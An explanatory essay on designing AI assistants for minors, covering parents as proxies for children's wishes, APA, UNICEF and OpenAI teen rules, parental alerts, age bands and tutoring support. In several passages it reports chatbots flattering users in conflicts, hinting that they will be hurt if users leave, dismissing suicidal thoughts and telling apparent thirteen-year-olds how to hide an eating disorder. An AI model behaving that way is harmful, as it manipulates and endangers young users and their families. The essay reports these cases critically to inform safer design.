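Emotional support is the chatbot use closest to the quarrel, and only 18% of American parents told McClain and colleagues that they would be comfortable with their teen getting it from a chatbot. It was the only use that a majority opposed. About 30% of parents in lower-income households were comfortable with it, so it matters which parents a company asks. Pew Research Center (2026) also asked teens whether they had used chatbots for emotional support, which is different from asking what they want.

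An article for BOLD, a website about children's learning and development, describes what parents in Norway, Japan and the United States told researchers about conversational agents for young children. Norwegian parents worried that such agents don't say "please" or "thank you" and fail to understand local accents. Japanese parents liked the idea of word games but doubted that an agent could immerse a child in a foreign language. In all three countries, parents worried about leaving social and emotional learning to technology, and many preferred to practise these skills with their children themselves. That is a reason to have an assistant send an upset child to her parent. But these are the parents' own wishes, and the article gives no answers from the young children to compare them with.

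*What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?* (2022) reports on workshops that asked 49 children and parents from several countries what they wanted. The children saw existing agents as warmer and more human-like than the parents did, but their ideal agents were more artificial. A parent who heard his son talk warmly to a smart speaker might have wrongly guessed that the boy wanted a more human one. The sample is small, and the workshops took place before ChatGPT.

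None of this research asked parents to predict how their own child wanted an assistant to behave and then checked the prediction with the child. Until someone does, a company can't know how much to rely on a parent's prediction.

### A procedure for using a parent's answer

A researcher should first check whether she needs a proxy. With suitable questions, children can report on their own quality of life from about five, according to the review of childhood cancer research, and the puppet interviews suggest that four-year-olds can answer simple questions about values. A reasonable rule is to rely on the parent for children under four, ask both parent and child from four to seven, and ask only the child from eight. A child of any age who is too ill or disabled to answer may need a proxy, but the researcher should try pictures or a communication device first. If a twelve-year-old refuses to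 take part, the researcher shouldn't ask her father what she would have said, because that would defeat the purpose of letting her refuse.

The parent and the child should answer separately. The form should ask the parent to predict the child's answer, say what would be best for her, and say what he wants. It should show him all three questions at the start, so that he knows he will be able to give his own opinion. *Developing a proxy version of the Adult social care outcome toolkit (ASCOT)* reports that adults who answered a social care questionnaire for someone else found this kind of arrangement more acceptable. Each question should include "I don't know" as an option. The form should also ask what the child has said or done that led him to his answers, because "she cried when her aunt told me about the last quarrel" is better evidence than "she trusts me".

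The researcher keeps the answers apart and records who gave them. This invented example is for a girl of seven:

| Question | Who answers | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What should the helper do?" | Girl | Ask her first | "Mum might ring her mum." |
| "What would she say?" | Mother | Tell me | "She tells me everything." |
| "What would be best for her?" | Mother | Help her tell me | "She has to learn to say it herself." |
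| "What do you want?" | Mother | Tell me | "I'd worry otherwise." |

The mother's prediction matches her own wish, not her daughter's answer. In one family that could be a coincidence. If it happens in most families, the parents are projecting, and the researcher shouldn't use parents' predictions in place of answers from children who can't give their own.

When parent and child disagree, the researcher should check that they had the same situation in mind, since the mother may have pictured bullying and the girl a squabble over a game. She shouldn't average their answers or ask them to resolve the disagreement in front of her. If they still disagree, the child's own answer is the better evidence of what the child wants, and the mother's prediction adds nothing to it. The mother's other two answers, about what she wants and what she thinks is best, still matter. A parent of a seven-year-old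 may choose to hear about quarrels, so her wish can determine what the assistant does even though it isn't evidence of what the girl wants. At twelve, the girl decides, and her mother's view of what is best becomes advice.

If the child can't answer, the parent's prediction may be the only evidence. The researcher should then ask someone who knows the child from another setting, such as a teacher or a grandparent, and report how much more often the two agree than they would by chance. If they often disagree, the company should choose a default that is easy to reverse.

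A parent has a stake if the answer affects what he will learn about the child, what he can control or how he will look. Nearly every parent has a stake in the question about the quarrel, since he is deciding whether he gets the message. Most parents with a stake are honest, but they may not notice how it affects their predictions. The researcher should count such a parent's answer as his own wish and look for evidence of the child's view from someone who would gain nothing from the report. If the question is whether an assistant should tell a parent that a child is afraid of him, his answer shouldn't affect the rule. A professional should set it after hearing from children old enough to say who they would have wanted to be told.

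## Turning answers and psychological guidance into rules for an assistant

A professional who sets the rule for a frightened child can draw on research about many other children. Neither the child nor her parent is likely to know this research. Developmental psychologists can sometimes warn a family about harms the family would not have thought to ask about. A company then has to combine those warnings with what minors and parents want, and write instructions that a model can follow.

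### Harms that families may not foresee

People can like advice that makes things worse. In experiments from 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues gave more than 1,600 adults AI advice about conflicts with other people. Those who got flattering advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the advice more highly and trusted the model more. A company that chose a model by asking them which they preferred would have chosen the harmful one. A twelve-year-old whose assistant tells her that her friend was horrible will probably be pleased too, and her father may think the assistant was being kind.

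Other harms are hard to imagine in advance. *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025) mentions reports of companion chatbots that encouraged violence against parents or dismissed a teenager's suicidal thoughts. *Beyond algorithms* (Vosloo and Aptel, 2025) notes that chatbots are becoming more persuasive and tend to take the initiative. A father who thinks of a chatbot as a talking encyclopedia won't think to ask whether it may message his daughter first.

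Psychologists can estimate how often such harms occur, but they can't determine scientifically how much each one matters. Suppose that quarrels ended two days sooner when parents knew about them. Someone would still have to decide whether that justifies a girl's loss of privacy, and the company needs the answers it has collected from minors and parents to make that decision.

### The main guidance and its evidence

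The American Psychological Association (APA), the largest professional body for psychologists in the United States, has issued two relevant health advisories. *Artificial Intelligence and Adolescent Well-being* (2025) defines adolescence as about ages 10 to 25, so some of its advice covers adults. The APA wants AI for adolescents to have more protective default settings than AI for adults, and clear limits on simulated relationships. One of its reasons is that adolescents are less likely than adults to question the accuracy and intent of what a bot tells them. Research on how readily younger people follow others' opinions makes this plausible, but most of it studied influence from people rather than AI.

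The APA's later advisory covers chatbots and wellness apps that people use for their mental health. The Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support* reports that the advisory warns about emotional dependency, designs that press users to keep talking, and models so agreeable that they confirm distorted thoughts. The APA also recognises that young people use chatbots because waiting lists for professional help can last months. Its firmest warning is that chatbots have mishandled crises, since anyone can check this in a transcript. The warning that isolated young people become especially dependent is harder to confirm, because lonely teenagers may turn to chatbots more in the first place.

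UNICEF, the UN children's agency, works from the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Version 3.0 of its *Guidance on AI and children*, published in December 2025, sets ten requirements for governments and companies, including safety, privacy, children's best interests and the inclusion of children. All ten bear on the quarrel to some degree, but they aren't ranked. A message to the girl's mother might make the girl safer but would certainly reduce her privacy. The Leiden Law Blog's *Growing up with AI* calls the principles in an earlier edition very vague and says "AI must be for all children" is a poor summary of a ban on discrimination. Before finalising the guidance, UNICEF asked governments and companies to try out a draft, and its *AI for children* mentions eight case studies from that trial. These can show that organisations are able to apply the guidance, but that doesn't establish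 that children fare better when they do.

UNICEF has since dealt with chatbots more directly in *When AI becomes a friend* (2026), a policy brief that compares how six jurisdictions regulate chatbots and AI companions, with separate recommendations for business.

In 2024, Nomisha Kurian of the University of Cambridge published a more practical list in a paper called *"No, Alexa, no!"*. The title refers to a case in which Amazon's voice assistant suggested that a ten-year-old touch a coin to the prongs of a half-inserted plug. Kurian argues that language models have an "empathy gap" because they can imitate warmth without understanding the child they are talking to. Her list has 28 questions for developers, teachers and families, such as whether a chatbot can interpret how children speak and whether it sends them to a responsible adult about sensitive matters. She drew the questions from reported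 cases and existing research. They are a good guide to what to check, but they don't show how common each harm is or what to do when a child asks the chatbot not to involve an adult.

### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

The Model Spec is OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior" (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The October 2025 edition has five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Nobody can override root rules, such as the ban on helping to create biological weapons. Only OpenAI can change system rules, and it gives a user's age as one reason to vary them. Instructions from developers who build products on the models come next, followed by instructions from users and then guidelines, which a model may drop if the context suggests it should. OpenAI says it puts as many instructions as possible at this lowest level to avoid being paternalistic.

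Two months later, OpenAI added Under-18 Principles for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) commits the company to putting teen safety first even when that conflicts with other goals, encouraging offline relationships, treating teens "like teens", and setting clear expectations. Models must take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, disordered eating, romantic roleplay and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. OpenAI's starting point for teenagers is safety, rather than the freedom it gives adults unless it finds a reason to limit it.

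In August 2026 OpenAI built these commitments into a separate mode. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that the mode starts automatically when a user gives an age of 13 to 17 or OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. The mode adds study tools, stricter limits on emotional language and more alerts for parents.

Under these rules, an ordinary quarrel wouldn't lead to a message home. The assistant would encourage the sixteen-year-old to talk to somebody offline but leave the decision to her. The principles don't cover her at seven or twelve, because ChatGPT's official minimum age is 13.

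The October edition gives parents no level of authority of their own. They can influence the model only through the settings OpenAI offers them, so the company decides how much power they have. In the same edition, OpenAI tells models to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. A message to a girl's mother is also hard to reverse, because nobody can make her mother forget what it said.

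OpenAI also had legal reasons to act. According to eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*, the company published the principles while facing several lawsuits that linked ChatGPT to suicide and psychosis. Legal pressure doesn't make the rules wrong, but it gives a company a stronger motive to prevent dramatic harms than common ones, such as an assistant's flattery discouraging a girl from making up with her friend.

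### The evidence behind four of the rules

Each of these rules depends on a claim about young people, though OpenAI doesn't always spell it out.

| OpenAI's rule for teens | The claim it depends on |
|---|---|
| No romantic language, encouragement of dependence or hints of feelings | Teens readily attach themselves to a machine that seems to care, and this harms them |
| Extra care with requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour | Teens hide dangers that an adult could help with |
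| Guidance towards an answer when a teen seems to be avoiding the work | Students learn more if they do the thinking, and teens often choose the shortcut |
| Alerts to linked parents about self-harm and eating disorders | Parents who find out early can help |

**Emotional language.** There is good evidence that minors attribute feelings to machines. In 2012 Peter Kahn and colleagues had 90 children and adolescents aged 9, 12 and 15 spend time with a humanoid robot that an adult secretly controlled. An experimenter then interrupted a game and put the robot in a closet while it protested. Most participants thought the robot had feelings and could be trusted with secrets. The fifteen-year-olds were less likely to think so, but more than half of them still saw it as a social being with a mind. Chatbots lack the robot's body but are much better at conversation.

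The evidence that attachment causes harm is weaker. In 2025 OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 adults who used a chatbot for four weeks. Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they had chosen how much to use it, so the loneliness may have come first. Whether changing a chatbot's wording protects teenagers is even less certain. ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026) reports that Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told the Associated Press her team had listed "hypothetical cues" that might make a teenager form a relationship with the model. The list is a sensible start, but the cues still need to be tested. Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* also points out that teens can turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm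 in its settings, which may undo some of the effect.

Some chatbots suggest that they will be hurt if the user leaves. This is manipulative whatever the user's age, so the ban on an assistant hinting that it has feelings is justified even without strong developmental evidence. Developmental research only makes the rule more urgent for young users.

Chatbots can help minors hide dangerous behaviour. ABC News reports that ChatGPT told watchdog researchers posing as thirteen-year-olds how to conceal an eating disorder. It is plausible that teenagers are safer when an adult knows what they are doing, but much depends on how the adult finds out. In a study published in 2000, Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr surveyed 703 Swedish fourteen-year-olds and their parents. Parents knew most when their children told them things freely, and this openness was more closely linked to staying out of trouble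 than parents' rules or questions were. The study doesn't prove that telling parents prevents trouble, since teenagers who behave well have less to hide. But it shows that surveillance can't simply replace a child's trust, so an assistant has reason to help a teenager tell her parents herself.

OpenAI has limited the rule to secrets about *unsafe* behaviour. If the company dropped the word "unsafe", the assistant would treat a girl's privacy as a warning sign even when she asked for help with an awkward friendship.

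**Homework.** This rule has the best evidence of the four. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people remember more if they try to recall material than if they reread it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practise maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that offered hints, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but in a later exam without AI, the pupils who had used it scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The pupils who got hints scored about the same in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

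OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, an early account of the document, already included an example in which a developer tells the model to give a ninth-grader hints instead of the solution to an algebra problem. A student can get around a reminder more easily than a developer's instruction, though. Torney and Radesky ask whether a frustrated teen could get the answer by persisting in the same chat or by logging out.

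Retrieval practice helps adults too, so its benefits don't explain why only teens get the reminders. OpenAI also has to argue that teens are worse than adults at choosing the harder way to learn. Cross-national research offers some support, since it finds that self-restraint keeps improving past 18. Schools' authority over homework is probably a better justification, and it has little to do with brain development.

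**Parental alerts.** Parents can help a great deal with some illnesses. In a 2010 trial by James Lock and colleagues, 121 adolescents with anorexia had either individual therapy or a treatment in which their parents took charge of their eating. A year after treatment ended, 49% of those in the family treatment had fully recovered, compared with 23% of those in individual therapy. But a therapist guided those parents. A parent who gets an alert without that guidance may panic, shout or take away the child's phone.

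Alerts can also be wrong. Suppose that a share $p$ of teens are in serious danger, the system flags a share $s$ of them, and it also flags a share $f$ of everyone else. The share of alerts that are correct is

$$\frac{sp}{sp+f(1-p)}$$

If 500 of 100,000 teens are in danger, a system that catches 90% of them flags 450 correctly. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other teens, it adds 995 false alarms, and only 31% of its alerts are correct. A trained person should therefore read the conversation before anyone writes to a parent. OpenAI promised such a review for signs of acute distress when it introduced parental controls in September 2025. It has since added alerts about eating disorders and says it limits what it shares with parents.

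Alerts may also miss the families that need them. Both the teen and the parent have to opt in, so a girl who fears her father's temper can avoid the alerts by refusing to link her account, but then she goes without the safeguard. Torney and Radesky note from experience with social media that most families never benefit from parental controls, because people don't understand or adopt them. They also want OpenAI to publish how long an alert takes to arrive and how often the system fails to send one.

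### What Google and Meta do differently

In 2025 Google began letting parents give children under 13 access to its Gemini assistant through Family Link, its system for supervising children's accounts. Parents could switch Gemini off, and Google advised them to tell their children that it isn't a person and not to share anything sensitive with it. A seven-year-old upset about a friend is unlikely to remember that advice, so the arrangement depends heavily on a parent being nearby.

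Meta, which owns Instagram, has changed its rules more abruptly. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal document that had allowed Meta's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passage and said it would train its systems to direct teens to expert help instead of discussing self-harm or eating disorders with them. In October it announced that parents would be able to block its AI characters and see what topics their teens discussed with its AI. In January 2026 it suspended teens' access to the characters while it built a new version.

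OpenAI alerts parents only when it suspects danger, but a list of topics would also tell them about their child's ordinary life. If the list shows "friendship" four times in a week, a mother doesn't know what happened but knows enough to ask. Some girls would welcome the question, but for others the assistant has in effect reported the quarrel, and parents who see only a topic may well imagine something worse. The APA's advice that adults should supervise and discuss young people's use of AI is general enough to support either company's approach.

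### Whether anyone asked minors

OpenAI names many adult advisers, including the APA, its own Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, and a network of physicians. *eWeek* reported that OpenAI had developed the Under-18 Principles "in collaboration with" the APA, but OpenAI says only that the APA reviewed an early draft and offered insights. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) describes a related set of policies that developers can use to filter content for teens. OpenAI consulted Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, an organisation concerned with AI and children, on these policies, which cover six areas, such as graphic violence and dangerous challenges. Inspired by them, everyone.ai wrote a further policy on chatbots that encourage overreliance or an exclusive relationship, which is closer to the case of a lonely girl after a quarrel.

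None of these announcements mentions consulting a minor. The launch of ChatGPT for Teens features young people who invented a search-and-rescue system and audio games for blind students. OpenAI presents them as examples of what users can achieve, but doesn't report asking them who should be told about a teenager's troubles.

UNICEF has documented much more input from children and young people. It invited children to comment on the first draft of its guidance and used a twelve-country study with children and caregivers for version 3.0. UNICEF's *Responsible AI for Children and Young People* drew on group discussions and a survey of nearly 54,000 respondents in 184 countries. The UN counts adults up to 24 as "young people", so the total doesn't show how many respondents were minors.

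In 2007, Laura Lundy of Queen's University Belfast argued that giving children a chance to speak meets only part of Article 12 of the Convention, and she proposed four tests for judging such exercises. *Space* means children have a safe opportunity to form and express a view. *Voice* means they get the help they need to express it. *Audience* means someone with the power to act listens, and *influence* means this person takes the view seriously and acts on it where appropriate. The table applies the tests to what the organisations have documented.

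| | Space | Voice | Audience | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Under-18 Principles | None documented | None documented | Adult experts spoke to the company; no minors documented | None documented |
| UNICEF's guidance | A study in twelve countries, and an earlier open consultation | Direct research with children | UNICEF, which can advise companies but not command them | UNICEF says that the study informed the text, without linking it to particular requirements |
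| UNICEF's survey | Wide, but only for those it could reach | Survey questions and group discussions | UNICEF, which passes the views on to governments | A joint statement, but no decision traced to it |

OpenAI may have talked to teenagers without announcing it, but talking to them isn't enough to pass Lundy's last test. A company could pass it by publishing what minors asked for, what it changed as a result, and why it rejected the rest. For example, if 70% of sixteen-year-olds wanted the assistant to warn them before alerting a parent, OpenAI could adopt the warning or explain in which emergencies a warning would be too dangerous.

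### Combining evidence, parents' choices and children's choices

A company can combine these sources by using each for a different purpose. It can use evidence to set a safety minimum that nobody can switch off. Above that minimum, parents choose within limits that narrow as the child grows. In the personal domain, the company can base the defaults on minors' answers and let each child change them.

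A rule belongs in the minimum if the harm is serious, a child of that age can't reliably foresee or escape it, and the rule does more good than harm across everyone it affects. More intrusive rules need better evidence. Weak evidence is enough to justify a rule against a chatbot telling a child that it misses her, because she loses almost nothing if the worry is mistaken. A rule that requires reporting her private conversations needs much stronger evidence.

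The effect on everyone includes girls who stop writing. Suppose that $N$ girls in serious danger mention a quarrel to the assistant. If it alerts someone only when it detects danger, and detects a share $s$ of cases, it gets help for $sN$ of them. If it reports every quarrel and a share $q$ of these girls stop confiding in it, the number is $(1-q)N$. Reporting everything reaches more girls in danger only if

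$$q<1-s$$

If 20 of 1,000 girls are in danger and the detection rate is 80%, the narrow rule finds 16 of them. If 30% of the girls stop writing, the broad rule reaches 14 and also reports 686 harmless quarrels. If only 10% stop, it reaches 18 and reports 882 harmless quarrels. Both rules may do worse than these figures suggest, because a parent who hears about a quarrel may miss the danger behind it, and even under the narrow rule some girls may stop writing because they know that alerts exist. A company could estimate $q$ by asking adolescents privately what they would stop telling an assistant that reported to their parents. Until it does, it has little basis for adding ordinary quarrels to the minimum. UNICEF Innocenti's *Children's Best Interests in Digital Policy and Practice* (2026) has a chapter headed "Create features that are smarter, not stricter", and here the smarter feature would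 be better detection.

Parents' choices come next. Parents can set stricter rules than the minimum, such as hours without the assistant, but they can't switch off help in a crisis. They also can't make a personal matter reportable by calling it a safety issue, although they have more say when the child is seven.

For the personal domain, the company uses what minors said. Suppose that 55% of the twelve-year-olds in a study want the assistant to help a girl tell her mother, 30% want it just to listen, and 15% want it to ask whether it may tell. If the company followed only the majority, the assistant would offer help with telling every time and annoy nearly a third of its users. The company could instead have the assistant ask, "Do you want ideas, or do you just want to talk?" A majority view is most useful for choices the assistant has to make before a child has told it anything about what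 she wants.

### The rule at seven, twelve and sixteen

Part of the rule for the quarrel is the same at every age:

> When a minor describes a falling-out with a friend, listen and ask what happened. Do not decide who was to blame after hearing only one side. Mention people offline who could help, without insisting. Do not claim to have feelings or to need the child's company. Never promise total secrecy. Do not tell anyone about an ordinary quarrel unless the rule for the child's age allows it.

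The ban on taking sides comes from the research on flattery, and the advice about people offline is common to the APA and OpenAI. The rest of the rule depends on age:

| | At seven | At twelve | At sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quarrel | Encourage her to tell a parent. If he has asked to hear about upsets, tell him that there was a quarrel, but not what she wrote | Ask whether a parent knows, and offer to help her find the words. Don't tell | Ask what kind of help she wants. Don't tell |
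| What she hears beforehand | "Your dad asked me to let him know if you're sad about a friend. Do you want to tell him, or shall I?" | "I won't tell your mum about this. If you might get badly hurt, a person may read it and get help." | The same, with the list of dangers that lead to a review |
| What starts a human review | Any sign that someone is hurting her, or that she may be hurt | Self-harm, abuse, disordered eating, contact with a dangerous stranger, sustained bullying | A serious risk to her life or health, abuse, or a serious threat to someone else |
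| What a parent can change | Whether he hears about quarrels | Hours of use, but not reports on friendships | Shared household matters only |

Whatever the child's age, the reviewer alerts a parent if the danger is real and that parent isn't part of it. If the parent may be part of it, the reviewer contacts a child-protection service instead. The girl should know before the message goes out, unless telling her first would put her in more danger.

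Suppose the twelve-year-old writes, "Promise you won't tell my mum. Ella says she'll post my photos." Ella is making a threat, which an assistant would miss if it treated this as an ordinary quarrel. Under the rule, the assistant would take the request for secrecy seriously, explain that it can't promise to keep the secret, and ask what kind of photos they are and whether Ella has done this before. If they are embarrassing sleepover pictures, it can help the girl ask a teacher or her mother to step in. If they are sexual, or Ella has been threatening her for weeks, the conversation goes to a reviewer.

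Under this table, some twelve-year-olds will stay miserable over quarrels that their mothers could have settled. If later research finds that this happens often and that reports seldom drive children away, the rule for twelve-year-olds should change.

### Expert language and adult control

A sixteen-year-old could object that adults already wanted to supervise her and are using psychology to justify it. She would have a point about some of the language that companies and journalists use. ABC News mentions that teenagers' brains "are not yet fully developed", which is true but doesn't support any particular rule. Someone could cite it to defend an alert about suicide, a ban on horror films or a father reading his daughter's diary. Since the APA counts people as adolescents until 25, someone could even cite it to defend rules for legal adults.

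Experts have no special authority over the value judgments in a rule. When a company calls something "developmentally inappropriate", it often combines an estimate of harm with a value judgment, so a teenager who disagrees with the judgment seems to be disputing the science.

But dropping the experts wouldn't give her more freedom. Parents and companies would still make rules for minors, based on instinct and fear of lawsuits, with no evidence she could challenge. Research has also supported adolescents' freedom. Psychologists found that fourteen-year-olds reason about treatment roughly as well as adults, and that parents learn more from what children freely tell them than from watching them.

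For each rule, the company should separately state the factual claim, with the evidence for it and how strong that evidence is, and the value judgment, with who made it. The rule on alerts might read: "Parents can help with eating disorders (good evidence, from supervised treatment). Alerts from an AI help too (no direct evidence). We think the chance of helping justifies the loss of privacy; of the sixteen-year-olds we asked, 40% disagreed." The percentage is invented, but publishing a real figure like it would show readers that adults had overruled a large minority and could be wrong.

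Minors also need a way to change the rules. A panel of adolescents could review the restrictions each year, and the company would have to respond publicly. The company could also set an end date, perhaps two years ahead, for every restriction that depends on weak evidence. The restriction would lapse on that date unless someone had found better evidence or adults were willing to defend it openly as their own preference.

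## Deciding whether the assistant should adapt to a user's stage of development

The rule for the quarrel differs at seven, twelve and sixteen, so the assistant needs a rough estimate of the girl's age. Often it has only the birth date she typed in, which may be false. The company also has to decide whether the assistant should adapt to age at all, or instead to something closer to maturity.

### Four options

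A company can exclude minors, give everyone the same cautious assistant, sort users into age bands, or adapt continuously to each person.

Anthropic excludes minors from its own Claude services. According to its *Age assurance on Claude*, users must confirm that they are 18 or over when they open an account. If Anthropic finds signs that a user is younger, it disables the account and emails the user a link to Yoti, an age-checking company. The user can get the account back by passing a check based on a selfie, an identity document or Yoti's app. Anthropic allows other organisations to build products for minors on its models under certain conditions, so a sixteen-year-old may still use the same model in a tutoring app.

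A company that hasn't designed or tested its assistant for children has a good reason to keep them out. But many American children under 13 already use chatbots that officially exclude them. A minor who gets past the age limit receives the adult version and has a reason to hide her age. If a girl mentions that she is sixteen while describing a quarrel, she may lose her account just when she wanted help. The company also can't openly ask its young users what they want.

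If the assistant applied one cautious standard to everyone, the company would not need to know anyone's age, and no minor could lose protection by lying about their age. This works well for rules that barely restrict adults, such as a ban on the assistant saying that it misses the user, but badly when adults have good reason to object. For example, a novelist may need a violent scene, and a forty-year-old woman may want frank advice about alcohol or sex. Caution also would not make the assistant suitable for all minors, because a seven-year-old could still find its replies too hard to read.

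OpenAI uses a single age band for everyone from 13 to 17. Age bands are useful because a company can publish them, which lets teenagers find out how the assistant behaves at their age, parents object to it, and outside testers check it. But a band treats very different people alike. Testers found no meaningful difference between how ChatGPT treated a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*.

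Narrower age bands would fit users' development better but require knowing their ages more exactly. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that a leading program for estimating age from photographs was wrong by about three years on average. A program with that error can't reliably tell a twelve-year-old from a fourteen-year-old.

Continuous adaptation would avoid sharp boundaries. A thoughtful nine-year-old could get fuller answers than most children her age, and a sixteen-year-old with a learning disability could get simpler ones. But nobody could predict how the assistant would treat a particular child. If it told a girl's mother about a quarrel because it had judged the girl immature, the girl would have no published rule to appeal to.

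A company could combine these options by banning emotional manipulation for all users, using age bands for parental alerts and adjusting the assistant's explanations to each person.

### Vocabulary and explanation

Hardly anyone would object to an assistant using easier words for a seven-year-old. A wrong guess is also easy to correct, because a seven-year-old can say she doesn't understand and a sixteen-year-old can say the answer is too childish. The assistant can also ask how much detail a user wants instead of estimating her age or maturity.

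An explanation reworded for a younger user should keep the same content. If a person may read a conversation about serious danger, a seven-year-old needs to know that. Leaving it out would make the explanation simpler but misleading.

Shorter answers aren't necessarily easier to read. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that replies were about half as long after OpenAI launched its teen mode. But in matched tests, their average reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth, according to The Indian Express. The testers compared ChatGPT before and after the launch, so an update to the underlying model could also have caused the change.

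A widely used readability formula, Flesch–Kincaid, shows how a short text can be hard to read:

$$\text{grade}=0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59$$

The formula doesn't include the length of the whole text. "Consider contacting a trusted professional immediately" has six words and 18 syllables, for a grade of about 22. "Please tell an adult you trust. Do it now" has nine words but scores below first grade. The formula is meant for longer passages, so these exact scores mean little, but the second message would clearly be better for a frightened twelve-year-old.

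### The amount of help

*Scaffolding* is support that a teacher withdraws as a learner becomes more skilled. David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term in 1976, in a study of a tutor who helped children aged three to five build a wooden pyramid. The tutor took over steps that a child couldn't manage and left the rest to the child. In a later experiment, Wood and colleagues found that children learned the task best from a tutor who gave more help after a failure and less after a success.

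A program can follow this rule if it can tell whether an answer is right. Many tutoring systems estimate the probability $p$ that a student has mastered a skill. If $s$ is the chance that she slips up despite knowing the skill, and $g$ is the chance that she guesses correctly without knowing it, then after a correct answer the estimate becomes

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)g}$$

Suppose that $p$ is 50%, $s$ is 10% and $g$ is 20%. One correct answer raises the estimate to 82%, while a wrong one would lower it to 11%. The system then uses the new estimate to choose its next hint. It adapts continuously, but only to a narrow skill in algebra or spelling, which is not evidence of the student's general maturity.

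Several experiments suggest that machines can give children useful support. In 2022, Ying Xu and colleagues randomly assigned 117 children aged three to six to hear a story from an adult or a conversational agent, with or without questions along the way. The questions improved the children's understanding, with similar benefits whether the adult or the agent asked them. In 2018, Jan de Wit and colleagues tested a robot that taught four- to six-year-olds words in a foreign language. Children's engagement declined less towards the end when the robot chose each task according to their earlier answers, but the improvement in long-term memory came from the robot's gestures.

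In the Turkish maths experiment with older students, hints prevented most of the damage an ordinary chatbot did to later exam results. The evidence from these studies is stronger for asking questions and offering hints than for gradually withdrawing help, because none of them followed children for months as the help decreased.

Scaffolding also fails if a student can skip it. When Common Sense Media's testers asked ChatGPT to do their homework with Study mode off, it usually suggested turning the mode on but still completed all 80 assignments. Before the teen mode, it had completed about 80% of them. Even during study hours set by a parent, a student could delete "@study" from the message box and have ChatGPT do the work.

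If a twelve-year-old has quarreled with her mother, the assistant might help her start a message to her mother the first time. The next time, it could ask her to write the opening herself and then comment on it. Later, it might only ask whether she has talked to her mother. A conversation like this has no answer key, so the assistant should ask how much help she wants instead of calculating it. A company that profits from frequent use has little reason to make its assistant less necessary, so testers should check whether the assistant reduces its help over time.

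### Protections

Protections need firmer boundaries, because a mistake can do serious harm before the user can correct it. If an assistant relaxed its rules for users who seemed mature, a fifteen-year-old who described her eating disorder calmly and in long words might lose protection. Research on adolescents' decisions also suggests that someone who reasons well when calm may cope less well under pressure.

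Protections should follow published age bands. Within a band, an assistant can temporarily add protection if a user seems to be in danger, but it shouldn't remove any because the user seems mature. A mature fifteen-year-old could fairly object that English law lets a doctor judge whether she understands enough to be given contraception. But a doctor, unlike an assistant, can question her in person and has to answer for the decision. Keeping the restrictions narrow is a better way to protect her freedom, because she can then get accurate health information without proving her maturity.

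### The values it acts on

When people say that an assistant should adapt its values, they can mean that it should apply the same values differently or that it should hold different values. The rule for the quarrel is an example of the first. It allows a message home when the girl is seven but not when she is sixteen, because her circumstances and authority have changed. At both ages, the assistant aims to protect her, be honest with her and leave her the decisions she can make. A company can publicly explain and defend this difference.

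The more controversial proposal is that an assistant should work out what a particular girl cares about and base its advice on that. If she seemed to want approval, it might say that her friends would respect her for apologising. If she seemed to value independence, it might say that she needs nobody's permission to stay angry. The case for this is that advice won't help her much if it appeals to nothing she cares about, and that families and cultures hold different values.

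But a child's values are still forming. An assistant that keeps appealing to a girl's wish for approval may make the wish stronger, and neither she nor her parents could easily tell. Carroll and colleagues described this problem, in which a system changes the person who will later judge it. The assistant may also guess wrong from the start, since even the picture survey can't reliably rank one child's values.

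The girl can still tell the assistant what matters to her. If she says she won't betray her friend's confidence, the assistant should take that into account when advising her in that conversation. It shouldn't store loyalty as a permanent trait of hers and act on it a year later.

### Testing whether a model can infer a stage

To adapt continuously to a user's maturity, an assistant would have to recognise the user's stage of development. In May 2026, researchers tested a version of this using the American psychologist Robert Kegan's theory of five increasingly complex ways of making sense of experience. People at stage 1 act on impulse. At stage 2, they focus on their own needs and treat rules as obstacles or tools. At stage 3, their relationships and other people's expectations shape who they are. At stage 4, they can judge those expectations by their own system of values, and at stage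 5 they can question that system too.

Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco (2026), in *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs*, wrote a questionnaire of 20 unfinished sentences, such as "When a promise is broken..." and "If I am asked to compromise...". They first had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write six sets of answers for each of 23 invented profiles. Twelve models then tried to identify the intended stage or transition between stages. Three of them, including Gemini, which had written the answers, labelled all 138 sets correctly.

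Real people were much harder to classify. The researchers recruited 83 adults aged 20 to 64, and three raters with basic training in Kegan's theory read each person's answers. All three raters agreed on 23 people, two agreed on 52, and each chose a different label for the remaining eight. The model's label matched the raters' in 46% of cases and was within half a stage in 83%.

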